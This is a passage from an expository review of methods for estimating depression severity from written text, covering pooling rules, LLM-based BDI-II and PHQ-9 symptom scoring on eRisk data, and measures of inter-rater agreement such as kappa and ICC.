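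*Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) repeated each comparison 40 times. Averaging did about as well as attention weighting. When the model did not use the interviewer's judgment, the correlation was 0.270 for averaging and 0.254 for attention weighting. The study predicted patients' experiences, not their depression, so it mainly shows that a more complicated rule isn't necessarily better.

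### Between the maximum and the mean

Several rules fall between the two. One averages only the highest-scoring chunks, and another calculates what share of chunks exceeds a threshold. The choice of settings can change which diary ranks higher:

| Rule | Diary A (one chunk at 0.9, nine at 0.1) | Diary B (ten chunks at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the top two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
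| Mean of the top three | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Share above 0.4 | 10% | 100% |
| Share above 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| Mean of all ten | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Averaging the top few chunks limits the damage from a single misreading without letting dozens of ordinary chunks dilute the score. Requiring several chunks to exceed the threshold has a similar effect. With 50 independent chunks and a 2% error rate, the chance of a false alarm falls from 64% to 26% if two chunks must exceed the threshold and to 8% if three must. But this rule would miss a diary with only one real suicidal statement. Longer texts also still tend to score higher, because the top three of 50 scores are usually higher than the top three of 5.

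Another approach is to choose relevant passages before scoring. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) uses psychiatric scales to pick out risky posts, on the grounds that using all of a user's posts may reduce accuracy. Manduru and Domeniconi select up to 20 passages for each BDI-II item and remove near-duplicates. If someone writes "I feel exhausted every day" and later "I am tired all the time", their system may keep only one.

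Dropping repeats makes sense for the BDI-II, which mostly grades intensity, and Manduru and Domeniconi's system matched people's exact answers more often than the earlier methods they tested. For the PHQ-9, dropping repeats could discard the most useful evidence. Two complaints of tiredness a week apart are better evidence of persistence than one, so a program that predicts PHQ-9 totals should remove repeats only within the same day.

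The share of chunks above a threshold fits a day-counting scale better. Its expected value doesn't rise with length, since a 2% error rate produces 2% false positives on average in both short and long texts. But it is imprecise in short texts, because with five chunks it can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. It also isn't clearly better than the mean. In *Measuring Adolescents' Well-being*, depression severity correlated at 0.24 with the share of strongly negative posts and at 0.23 with average negativity.

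*Screening accuracy of a 14-day smartphone ambulatory assessment of depression symptoms* describes Moodpath, an app that applies such a rule to people's own ratings. It prompts users to rate each symptom at least four times in 14 days and counts the symptom if more than half of the ratings exceed a cutoff. The resulting score shared 58% of its variation with the PHQ-9. A program could treat a dated diary similarly by taking the highest score within each day and then counting the days above a threshold. This would keep a long entry about one bad night from counting as several bad days. But diarists choose when to write, without scheduled prompts like Moodpath's, so someone who writes only on bad days would look worse than they are.

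A program can also learn how much weight to give each passage. Yang argues that averaging post scores or taking the highest one ignores the order of the posts and how informative each one is, so he uses attention weighting instead. His system's F1 was 0.969 on WU3D, but he didn't test a mean or maximum with the same embeddings, so the result doesn't show that attention was responsible for the score.

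His comparison with MSTPNet, a model that accounts for how long symptoms last, is also unreliable. He lists its accuracy as 97.1% and the share of depressed users it found as only 76.6%. Half the users in his data were depressed, so a model that missed that many could be at most about 88% accurate. MSTPNet's figures must therefore come from different data or contain an error.

The simplest solution may be to report the peak and persistence separately. Diary A would get a peak of 0.9 with one chunk in ten above 0.4, and diary B a peak of 0.5 with all ten chunks above 0.4. Diary A's result would be a reason to read its worst passage, while diary B's would suggest a lasting problem. Clinical researchers already separate such measures. *Examining the predictive utility of suicidal ideation characteristics*, for instance, recorded the frequency, duration, controllability and intensity of suicidal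 thoughts at their worst point in the past month.

*Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning* offers some evidence that separating a person's average from their deviations helps prediction. Among adolescents who had recently left hospital, a model that used each person's running average and their deviation from it predicted next-day suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for a model that used only the previous day's scores. The better model also used more days of data, which may explain part of its advantage. A deviation is different from a peak, though, because it can reveal an unusually bad day for someone whose scores are normally low, even if the same score would be ordinary for someone else.

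## Scoring symptoms and narratives instead of words

Every pooling rule starts from one score per chunk, and a high score doesn't show whether it came from sleeplessness, guilt or a misread joke. Two other approaches avoid this problem. One is to look for evidence on each questionnaire item, grade the items separately and add up the grades. The other is to rate the narrative as a whole, including how the writer tells the story and makes sense of it.

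### From search to item score

Manduru and Domeniconi's system, published in November 2026, fills in the BDI-II from a person's Reddit posts. Its item on tiredness has four answers, from no more tired than usual (0) to too tired for most usual activities (3). Suppose one person wrote these six invented posts:

- A: "I feel exhausted every day."
- B: "I'm tired all the time."
- C: "I had to sit down halfway through hanging out the washing."
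- D: "My sister has been exhausted since the baby came."
- E: "If I worked nights I'd be exhausted."
- F: "I'm so tired of this government."

The system then works in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model, Gemma 3 27B, reads each post and copies out the shortest first-person passage that expresses a symptom, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Its instructions rule out other people's symptoms (D), hypothetical cases (E) and symptom words that don't report a symptom (F). The program drops passages with a confidence below 0.70 and any that don't appear word for word in the post, because language models sometimes invent quotations.
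2. **Selection.** The program keeps a few passages that together represent all the extracted ones.
3. **Evidence check.** The model decides whether the selected passages show the symptom in the writer. If its verdict is "absent", the item scores 0. If it is "present" or "uncertain", the item goes on to grading.
4. **Grading.** The model reads the passages, the full posts they came from and the four answers, and chooses a score from 0 to 3.

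For the selection step, the value of a set of passages *S* is

*F*(*S*) = Σₑ max [*R*(*e*′) × sim(*e*, *e*′)],

where the sum covers every extracted passage *e*, and the maximum is over the passages *e*′ in *S*. *R*(*e*′) is the relevance of *e*′ to the item and its answers, and sim is the similarity of two embeddings, with 1 for identical ones. Suppose the relevance is 0.8 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.7 for C, and the similarity is 0.9 between A and B and 0.3 between C and either of them. A alone has the highest value, 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 1.76, so the program picks it first. Adding C would raise the value by 0.46 and adding B by only 0.03, because A already covers B. The program adds C and then stops, since it requires each addition to gain at least 20% of what the first passage did. The grader might then choose 2, because C shows tiredness interrupting an ordinary chore.

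### The eRisk questionnaire task

Manduru and Domeniconi tested the system on data from eRisk, an annual competition on detecting mental health risks from online text. From 2019 to 2021, one of its tasks was to predict how Reddit users had answered the BDI-II. The three collections cover 20, 70 and 80 people, who had written about 390 to 520 posts each on average. *Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation* (2022) describes the four measures:

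- The Average Hit Rate (AHR) is the share of the 21 answers that the system predicts exactly.
- The Average Closeness Rate (ACR) gives partial credit: two thirds for an answer that is off by one, one third for two and nothing for three.
- The Average Difference between Overall Depression Levels (ADODL) is 1 minus the error in the total score divided by 63.
- The Depression Category Hit Rate (DCHR) is the share of people whose predicted total falls in the right severity category.

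Random guessing would get about 25% of the answers exactly right. The closeness measures make weak predictions look better than they are. A system that missed every answer by one would have an AHR of zero but an ACR of 67%. An ADODL of 84% means an average error of 10 points, about the width of a severity band.

The categories also differ from those in the BDI-II manual. *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* (2025) points out that eRisk uses the categories of the previous edition, in which 0 to 9 is minimal and 10 to 18 is mild. In the BDI-II, minimal runs from 0 to 13, so a score of 12 is mild in eRisk but minimal according to the manual.

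### Rules against vague and misattributed evidence

Manduru and Domeniconi's grading instructions address both the peak problem and the keyword problem. The model must choose the highest level that is "clearly and repeatedly supported across the evidence" and must not over-rate "a single weak, vague, or ambiguous mention". It must also ignore quotations, hypotheticals, general advice and passages about someone else.

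The requirement for repeated support is hard to meet because the selection step removes repetition. On average, the system extracts seven or eight passages per item and keeps fewer than two, so the grader will often have only one passage and the rest of the post it came from.

The published tests don't show whether these rules help, because every version of the system used the same grading instructions. Selecting passages to remove repeats raised the share of exact answers by 7.2, 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points in the three collections. The number of passages about a symptom was almost unrelated to the person's true answer (correlations of 0.02 to 0.03), but it correlated at about 0.5 with the grader's scores when the grader received all the passages. The grader was evidently treating repetition as severity, and the instruction to look for repeated support may have encouraged this. The evidence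 check had a smaller effect, changing the share of exact answers by +1.7, −0.7 and +1.0 points.

The extraction step provides somewhat better evidence for the first-person rule. In the 2019 collection, 441 posts contain a sentence annotated as showing a symptom. Extraction found 297 of them while selecting 86 posts per person, whereas a search by embedding similarity found 230 while selecting 123. For the item on worthlessness, the similarity search had selected a post assuring another person that they were *not* worthless. But extraction also differs from the simpler search in using a language model to read every post, so some of the gain may come from that and not from the rule.

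On items with at least one extracted passage, the complete system predicted 36.1%, 34.2% and 36.3% of answers exactly, beating the best rival by 3.0, 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points. The 0.4-point lead, in 2020, amounts to about four answers out of 946.

### Reasoning from indirect evidence

Many people describe a symptom without naming it. *Words Are the Voice of the Mind* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents UMer, a system designed to capture such evidence. It first summarizes a person's posts into a profile of their habits and way of expressing themselves. It then rewrites each BDI-II item as several searches in everyday language and retrieves 25 posts. A language model sorts these into direct and indirect evidence and chooses the answer the person would probably give.

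In one example, a user wrote about sitting alone all day but also posted jokes. A rival system treated the jokes as evidence that the user could still enjoy things and scored loss of pleasure as 1. UMer's profile described the user as softening stress with humour, so UMer discounted the jokes and scored it as 2, which matched the user's own answer. The same reasoning could score a person who is simply cheerful too high, because the profile can make evidence against depression count as neutral or even as evidence for it.

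The table compares results on all 21 items. The older method comes from *Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation* and uses manually annotated sentences. The last row for each year shows the result of putting everyone in the most common eRisk category.

| Collection | System | Answers exactly right | Average error in total | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Manduru and Domeniconi | 36.3% | 11.2 points | 34.3% |
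| 2020 | UMer with GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 10.0 points | 40.0% |
| 2020 | Older similarity method | 35.4% | 9.3 points | 50.0% |
| 2020 | "Mild" for everyone | – | – | 32.9% |
| 2021 | Manduru and Domeniconi | 30.7% | 14.5 points | 20.3% |
| 2021 | UMer with GPT-5.2 | 32.1% | 11.8 points | 47.9% |
| 2021 | Older similarity method | 27.7% | 11.6 points | 51.3% |
| 2021 | "Severe" for everyone | – | – | 42.5% |

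The newer systems predict single answers better than the older method but don't predict totals better. UMer's category results are hard to compare with the others. According to its paper, UMer sorts totals by the BDI-II bands, while eRisk uses older bands. UMer's highest category result for 2021, 52.11% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, matches 37 out of 71 people and can't come from 80 people, even as an average of three runs. The rival systems' figures do fit 80, so UMer was probably scored on fewer people.

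Xu, Chen and colleagues also tested UMer without each of its parts. Removing the profile lowered the share of people in the right category in 2020 from 40.0% (28 people) to 28.6% (20 people). But retrieving 15 posts instead of 25 lowered it just as much, and retrieving 30 lowered it to 34.3%. Because a minor setting changes the results this much, they are weak evidence for any one component. The chosen setting of 25 posts also did best on the same 70 people, which may have inflated the main result.

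### Counting symptoms or reasoning freely

A simpler way to use symptoms is to count the ones a text mentions. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, from September 2026, compared this with letting a language model reason freely about a post and then name a severity level. To get the count, the model marked each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms as present, absent or unclear, and gave a quotation for each one present. A fixed rule then turned the count into a severity level. No symptoms meant the lowest level, and five or more meant severe, because a diagnosis of major depression requires five. A second version of the rule used thresholds fitted to 600 labelled posts.

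The study used 706 posts from each of two Reddit collections. DepSeverity consists of the relabelled stress posts discussed earlier, while DepSign comes from mental health forums. The table gives the weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the labels from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) and penalizes large errors more than small ones.

| Collection | Model | Free reasoning | Count, fitted thresholds | Count, fixed thresholds |
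|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepSeverity | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.504 | 0.526 | 0.423 |
| DepSeverity | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.462 | 0.499 | 0.395 |
| DepSeverity | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.340 | 0.489 | 0.322 |
| DepSign | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.207 |
| DepSign | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| DepSign | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.112 | 0.264 | 0.255 |

For the two larger models, counting symptoms never did significantly better than free reasoning. Its small lead on DepSeverity appeared only with thresholds fitted to 600 labels that free reasoning didn't use. Counting did help Qwen, a much smaller model, on DepSign. When Qwen reasoned freely, it called 526 of the 706 posts severe, though only 50 were. Requiring five symptoms prevented most of these errors.

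The same requirement makes counting miss severe cases. On DepSign, DeepSeek missed 16 of the 50 severe posts when it reasoned freely and 42 when the label came from counting symptoms with the fixed rule. To find the cause, the study had each model go through the nine symptoms and then choose the label itself. The models missed 13 to 19 severe posts this way, but applying the fixed rule to the same symptom lists missed 37 to 44, so the counting caused the additional misses. A post only about wanting to die contains one symptom, so the rule can't rate it as severe.

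But counting was more consistent. When the study repeated the test on DepSeverity, free reasoning changed 105 labels for Claude and 132 for DeepSeek, while counting changed 21 and 29. A reader can also check each quotation. The study recorded only whether a symptom was present, so it doesn't show how well counting graded symptoms would work.

### Symptoms the text never mentions

Most short texts don't mention most symptoms, and a diary that never mentions sleep doesn't show that the diarist sleeps well. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025), mental health professionals marked 12 kinds of symptom in 1,017 social media posts and found an average of 2.4 per post. Suicidal thoughts or self-harm appeared in 56.5% of the posts and changes in appetite in 3.4%. Appetite change is a standard symptom of depression,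 so it is very unlikely that so few of these writers had it, and people probably rarely post about it.

Writers also seldom say that they don't have a symptom. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, the models marked a symptom as absent in at most 0.54% of judgements, so they labelled nearly every symptom they didn't find "unclear". But a questionnaire total needs a number for every item, and the usual solution is to enter zero, which counts a symptom the writer never mentioned as absent.

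Manduru and Domeniconi's main evaluation leaves out items for which the system extracted no passage, and a second evaluation scores them as zero. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how people had answered those items. The average answer was about 1.1 in 2019, 1.0 in 2020 and 1.3 in 2021, almost the same as the averages for all items (1.2, 1.1 and 1.4). Only about a third of the answers to those items were zero in 2019, two fifths in 2020 and a fifth in 2021. The system will have missed some mentions, but its failure to find a passage about a symptom gave almost no indication of whether the person had that symptom.

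In 2021, the system found nothing on seven or eight items per person, and scoring those items as zero lowered the average total by about 10 points. This probably explains why it put only 20.3% of people in the right category, less than half the share it would have got right by labelling everyone "severe".

A program could fill each gap with the person's average on the other items. Manduru and Domeniconi didn't test this, and they suggest leaving the items open for a clinician to ask about. Using the average would suit these collections, but it would be a poor choice where people write mainly about their worst symptoms.

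Software can also ask questions. In a pilot task at eRisk in 2025, entrants' programs talked with twelve personas, which language models simulated from real people's writings, and estimated their BDI-II totals. Miyaguchi and colleagues instructed their program to guide the conversation through the BDI-II's topics without asking directly about depression. CLEF eRisk's *Call for Participation* for 2026 lists conversational detection as the first task. Asking about sleep can provide information missing from a person's existing text, but it requires the person to take part, which scoring existing text was meant to avoid.

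### Symptom directions inside a language model

The systems above rely on what a language model writes about a text. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (September 2026), Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues instead looked at the numbers that Gemma 3 27B computes while reading. They sorted 51 symptom descriptions from questionnaires and diagnostic manuals into mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. For each group, they averaged the model's internal numbers at one layer to get a direction. They then measured how far 423 other excerpts from a memoir of depression, a handbook and Reddit pointed in each direction.

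Each group of excerpts had a higher median on its own direction than the other groups did. But the scores don't identify the symptom in a single excerpt. Excerpts about mood had a median of −0.08 on the mood direction and 0.85 on the suicidality direction, and excerpts about bodily symptoms also scored highest on suicidality. A program that picked each excerpt's highest score would label most of them as suicidal. The sources may explain part of the difference between groups, because all the mood excerpts came from the two books and three quarters of the suicidality excerpts came from Reddit.

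A separate direction for depression in general ranked a random depressive excerpt above a random description of a happy moment 78.9% of the time. The two groups' scores still overlapped heavily, with medians of 0.229 and 0.218. The happy moment with the highest depression score was "Their sore throat cleared up". Zhu and colleagues conclude that the score isn't reliable for single excerpts. They also rewrote every excerpt in the third person before the test, which removed the difference between the writer's symptoms and someone else's, so the score would work poorly on a diary that discusses other people.

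### Rating the whole narrative

Depression may also affect how people tell a story, such as whether they reach any resolution or blame themselves for everything that happens. *Multi-Level Narrative Evaluation Outperforms Lexical Features for Mental Health* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, April 2026) tested this on 830 Chinese texts from therapeutic writing sessions, in which people wrote for 20 to 30 minutes about an emotional experience. The writers were aged 9 to 50 and came from six projects, including one for children after an earthquake and one for users of an online medical platform.

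The researchers compared three kinds of text feature:

- Word counts came from the Chinese version of LIWC.
- Sentence embeddings supplied measures of how similar each sentence was to the next and to the whole text.
- GPT-4o rated the narrative. Some ratings concerned structure, such as whether the story had a setting, a complication and a resolution. Others concerned clinical content, such as biased thinking and how much distress the writer reported.

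The table shows how well each set of features predicted questionnaire scores. *R*² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse.

| Features | Depression *R*² | Anxiety *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender only | 0.311 | 0.130 |
| Word counts | 0.207 | 0.140 |
| Sentence embeddings | −0.014 | −0.034 |
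| GPT-4o narrative ratings | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| Age, gender and word counts | 0.308 | 0.199 |
| Age, gender, word counts and embeddings | 0.294 | 0.192 |
| Everything | 0.332 | 0.235 |

Narrative ratings predicted depression better than word counts did, as the title claims, but age and gender predicted it slightly better still. Adding all three kinds of text feature to age and gender raised *R*² by only 0.021, which is much less than the result for age and gender alone varied between the five parts of the data used for testing (a standard deviation of 0.115). Ma and colleagues write that the narrative ratings substantially outperformed age and gender, which is true for anxiety but not for depression scores.

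Age probably predicts depression here because it indicates which project a writer came from. The projects recruited very different people and used different questionnaires. The researchers put the scores on a common scale by dividing each by its questionnaire's maximum. GPT-4o's ratings may predict depression partly for the same reason as age. A ten-year-old's story will usually have a simpler structure than an adult's, so a model could use the structure to identify the children's projects and predict their typical scores. Testing the ratings within each project, or on a project left out of training, would show how well they predict depression apart from differences between projects. Ma and colleagues also didn't test age and gender with the narrative ratings alone.

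The text was more useful for sorting people into four levels of depression. The AUC was 0.629 with age and gender, 0.675 after adding word counts and embeddings, and 0.699 after also adding the narrative ratings. The ratings therefore seem to improve the classification, but much less than the comparison with word counts alone suggests.

The poor result for embeddings doesn't apply to embeddings in general, because Ma and colleagues used them only to measure how similar sentences were.

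They also conclude that how a narrative is organized matters more than its vocabulary. But the most influential feature for depression was the rating of biased thinking, followed by age and then the rating of reported distress. Both ratings depend heavily on what the writer says, and they didn't test the structural ratings separately. They also didn't compare GPT-4o's ratings with human experts' ratings, so a high score for biased thinking could partly reflect something else, such as the length of the text.

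## What expert ratings measure and how far experts agree

Researchers often compare a program's scores with expert ratings, but they use "expert rating" for at least four different judgements. The expert may be a clinician who interviewed the person, a clinician who only read the text, someone who knows the person well, or an annotator who marks sentences. These raters have different information, so they can disagree about the same person even when they are all careful.

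### Who is judging, and from what

| Rater | What they have | What they can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who interviewed the person | Answers, voice and manner, and the chance to ask more | What the person hides or hasn't noticed |
| Clinician who read only the text | Whatever the writer chose to put down | What the writer left out, and how they look and sound |
| Someone who knows the person well, such as a teacher | Behaviour over months, and changes in it | Private thoughts, and life outside the setting they share |
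| Trained annotator marking sentences | A sentence or short passage | Usually, how long a symptom has lasted and how ill the writer is overall |

If a patient mentions bad sleep, an interviewer can ask how many nights it affects and whether a new baby is the cause. *ADAPTS* (2026) describes clinicians' scales, such as the Hamilton and the Montgomery–Åsberg (MADRS), as combining the patient's own report with the clinician's observations. An interview rating is therefore only partly independent of self-report. It also depends on the clinician, because raters have their own thresholds, as *ADAPTS* notes. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) presents a language-model system for flagging clinicians' ratings that may not follow the scale's rules.

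A clinician who reads a diary has the same text as the software and can't ask the writer about missing information. Some signs don't appear in text. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that read transcripts of three simulated interviews with 108 clinicians who watched one or more of the recordings. The models and clinicians judged 100 signs and symptoms as absent, present or not assessable. Nine of these, such as blunted affect (showing little emotion) and restless movement, depend on seeing the patient. GPT-5.1 marked these nine "not assessable" 63% of the time, compared with 3.9% for individual clinicians.

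A teacher may notice that a pupil who used to joke has gone quiet, which a single essay can't show. HEAE uses teachers' ratings for this kind of evidence. But people can hide depression from those around them. In *What type of happiness are you looking for?*, Arseniev-Koehler, Mozgai and Scherer (2018) studied 698 interviews from the project that produced DAIC-WOZ. One participant who scored almost the maximum on the PHQ-8 believed their best friend would describe them as happy, though nobody asked the friend.

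Annotators judge what a sentence expresses, so they are right to mark "I haven't slept properly all week" as a sleep problem even if the cause is flu. Two annotators could therefore agree on every sentence in a diary and still not have a good estimate of how depressed its writer is.

Self-report has an advantage over all four, because only the person lived through all fourteen days and knows their own thoughts. But people can misremember, lack insight or prefer not to admit a symptom. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues cite validation studies in which the PHQ-9 identified 88% of the people professionals judged depressed, and the PHQ-8 about 77%. A program that reproduced PHQ-8 totals perfectly would therefore miss many people whom a clinician would identify.

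### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of texts that two raters label the same way. Like accuracy, it is misleading when most texts get the same label. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 diaries and each flags 10 as showing depression. If only 5 diaries are flagged by both, then both pass 85, and they agree on 90% of the diaries. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 diaries that at least one of them flagged.

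Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

where *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If each clinician had flagged a random tenth of the diaries, both would have flagged 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both would have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so *Pₑ* is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

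If each clinician had flagged half the diaries and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa is 0.18 when nearly all the eyes get the same verdict and 0.77 when the verdicts are evenly split. A kappa from a psychiatric clinic is therefore hard to compare with one from a school, where far fewer people are depressed. Some statisticians call it a paradox that kappa can be low when agreement is high. In screening for depression, the low value is a useful warning because clinicians can easily agree on dozens of cheerful diaries and still disagree on the few worrying ones, which matter more.

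Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, so rating a severe case "moderate" counts as much as rating it "none". Weighted kappa avoids this by giving each disagreement its own penalty:

κ*w* = 1 − (Σ *wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ*) / (Σ *wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*).

Here *Oᵢⱼ* is the share of texts that the first rater puts in level *i* and the second in level *j*, *Eᵢⱼ* is the share expected by chance, and *wᵢⱼ* is the penalty. With the common penalty (*i* − *j*)², a disagreement of three levels gets nine times the penalty of a disagreement of one. Two raters can therefore have a high weighted kappa even if they rarely choose the same level, as long as they are usually close.

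### Correlation, ICC and a constant overestimate

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, a difference due to the person, a difference due to the rater and random error. The version for absolute agreement is

ICC = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ),

where the three variances measure how much scores differ because of the person, the rater and error. Another version, for consistency, leaves out σ²ᵣ and so ignores the fact that one rater may always score higher than another. An ordinary correlation ignores this too.

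Suppose one clinician gives four people PHQ-9 estimates of 4, 8, 12 and 16, and a second clinician rates each person 6 points higher, at 10, 14, 18 and 22. The correlation and the consistency ICC are both 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.60. With a cutoff of 10, the first clinician flags two people and the second flags all four. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions of the ICC, because a higher value for consistency indicates a systematic difference between raters.

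Some researchers report only the correlation between raters' scores. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a second rater scored a tenth of the recorded Hamilton interviews. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.99, which the study presents as excellent reliability. The raters ranked patients in almost the same order, but the correlation can't show whether one rater always gave higher scores.

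The same problem affects language models. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 automated raters, and applied them to 189 interviews. Typical versions of two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Per 100 people, of whom 30 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, the Qwen rater would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral rater would flag 80 and miss one. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale whose zero is in the wrong place, which can rank people correctly by weight and still show most of them as too heavy.

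Pairs of raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed, on average, about whether to flag 40% of people. When Lin took the raters in this group with finer-grained scores and made them flag the same number of people, they still disagreed about 18%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from raters flagging different numbers of people. The rest was about which people to flag, and subtracting a constant from a rater's scores can't fix that.

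### The ceiling that unreliable ratings set

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not error. If raters disagree a lot, even a perfect program can't match their ratings closely, because part of each rating is noise. The correlation to expect between two measures is

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

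Suppose clinicians' ratings have a reliability of 0.60 and a text score has a reliability of 0.85. The ratings then correlate with what they measure at √0.60 = 0.77, and the text score at √0.85 = 0.92. Even if both measure exactly the same thing, we can expect them to correlate at no more than 0.77 × 0.92, or about 0.71. A program that correlates with these ratings at 0.65 is therefore close to the limit, although 0.65 looks unimpressive on its own.

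Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. The average of *k* raters, each with reliability *ρ*, has a reliability of *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). For three raters with a reliability of 0.60 each, the average has a reliability of 0.82, which raises the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.83.

The formula is valid only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. They are often related when the expert and the program read the same text. If a diarist copies out a despairing letter without naming its author, both may rate the despair as the diarist's own. Such shared errors raise the correlation, possibly above the ceiling the formula gives, without making either rating more accurate.

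### How far interviewers agree

Lin recounts a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed about the diagnosis. Psychiatrists responded to such results with explicit diagnostic criteria and structured interviews. The study of absolutist words used a structured interview. A second rater watched a tenth of the recordings, and the raters' agreement on a diagnosis of major depression, measured by kappa, was 0.84.

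Agreement can be much lower when each patient has two separate assessments. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression in trials of the current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5. This test-retest figure reflects patients giving different answers and clinicians asking different questions, whereas a second rater who watches a recording sees the same answers as the first. The two studies also differed in their patients and procedures, so the use of separate assessments can't be the only explanation for the gap. Unreliable interviewing in general doesn't explain the low kappa, because post-traumatic stress disorder reached 0.67 in the DSM-5 trials, according to Florian Seemüller's contribution to *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual.

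A high figure can also hide errors on individual symptoms. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested scoring of the 21-item Hamilton scale with ten standardized patients, who are played by people following a script. Three senior psychiatric nurses wrote the scripts, each with a correct score, and took turns playing the patient and conducting the interview. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, then scored each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

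| Comparison with the script | Experts | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for total score | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Items with a perfect ICC | 11 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| ICC for weight loss | 1 | 0 |
| Largest error in total score | 2 points | 6 points |

ChatGPT gave every patient a zero for weight loss, although the correct scores varied. It gave a 3 on some items about insomnia and bodily symptoms, but the scores should have been between 0 and 2. It also added up the item scores wrongly in 10 of its 30 assessments.

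The total ICC stayed high partly because errors on different items can cancel out, as when an inflated score for insomnia offsets a missed weight loss. It was also high because the patients varied widely in severity, with scripted totals from 2 to 27 and a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. With this spread, an ICC of 0.974 implies a typical error of about 1.5 points. If the standard deviation had been 3 points, errors of the same size would have given an ICC of about 0.79. An ICC from a mixed group is therefore weak evidence of how well a rater can distinguish patients with similar severity.

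The experts' near-perfect result probably overstates how well clinicians do with real patients. The interviewers didn't see the correct scores, but they belonged to the small team that wrote the scripts. An actor who knows the script is also likely to answer more clearly than someone who is ill. A low ICC can also be misleading. Both the experts and ChatGPT had an ICC of about zero for insight (whether patients recognize that they are ill), because nearly all the scores were zero, which left almost no variation to detect.

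### How far readers and listeners agree

*Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of severity ratings made from text alone. Three psychiatrists read 77 notes that other psychiatrists had written about patients with depression, and rated each patient from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). They had first practised on 70 other notes and discussed the ten on which any two of them differed by two points or more.

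Each pair of the three psychiatrists reached a weighted kappa of 0.77 or 0.78, which researchers usually describe as substantial agreement. Yet all three gave the same score to only 22 of the 77 notes. Two of them agreed on another 46, and all three gave different scores to the remaining nine. Weighted kappa can still be high in such cases because it penalizes one-point disagreements only lightly.

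GPT-4o reached a weighted kappa of 0.85 against the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings. An average is more reliable than any single rating, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o outperformed the psychiatrists. If we treat weighted kappa as roughly equivalent to a correlation, a fourth psychiatrist who agreed with the three as well as they agreed with each other would be expected to reach about 0.84 against their average. GPT-4o therefore did about as well as another psychiatrist would have. When it differed from the average, it scored 22 notes higher and 9 lower. Li, Zirikly and colleagues found that it sometimes gave too much weight to one or two findings from the psychiatrist's examination, or to mentions of anxiety.

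A clinical note is much easier to rate than a diary because a psychiatrist has already examined the patient and written down what matters. Even so, agreement between GPT-4o and the psychiatrists was 0.92 for longer notes but 0.72 for shorter ones. The researchers had no ratings from the clinicians who saw the patients in person, so they couldn't check whether the scores based on the notes were right.

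*Assessing Depression Severity From Speech* (Langley, 2023) compared brief impressions with a fuller assessment. Twelve clinicians estimated severity from one-minute recordings of 72 people. Their estimates had an ICC of 0.47 with the MADRS, compared with 0.29 for an AI model that used the words and 0.35 for one that used the sound. But the clinicians' errors were larger, at about 11.0 points on the 60-point scale, against 10.0 for the model that used the words and 9.7 for one that used both words and sound. This is probably because a model can keep its errors small by predicting close to the average for everyone, which does little to separate mild cases from severe ones. The clinicians also had an advantage over someone reading a diary, because they could hear the person's voice.

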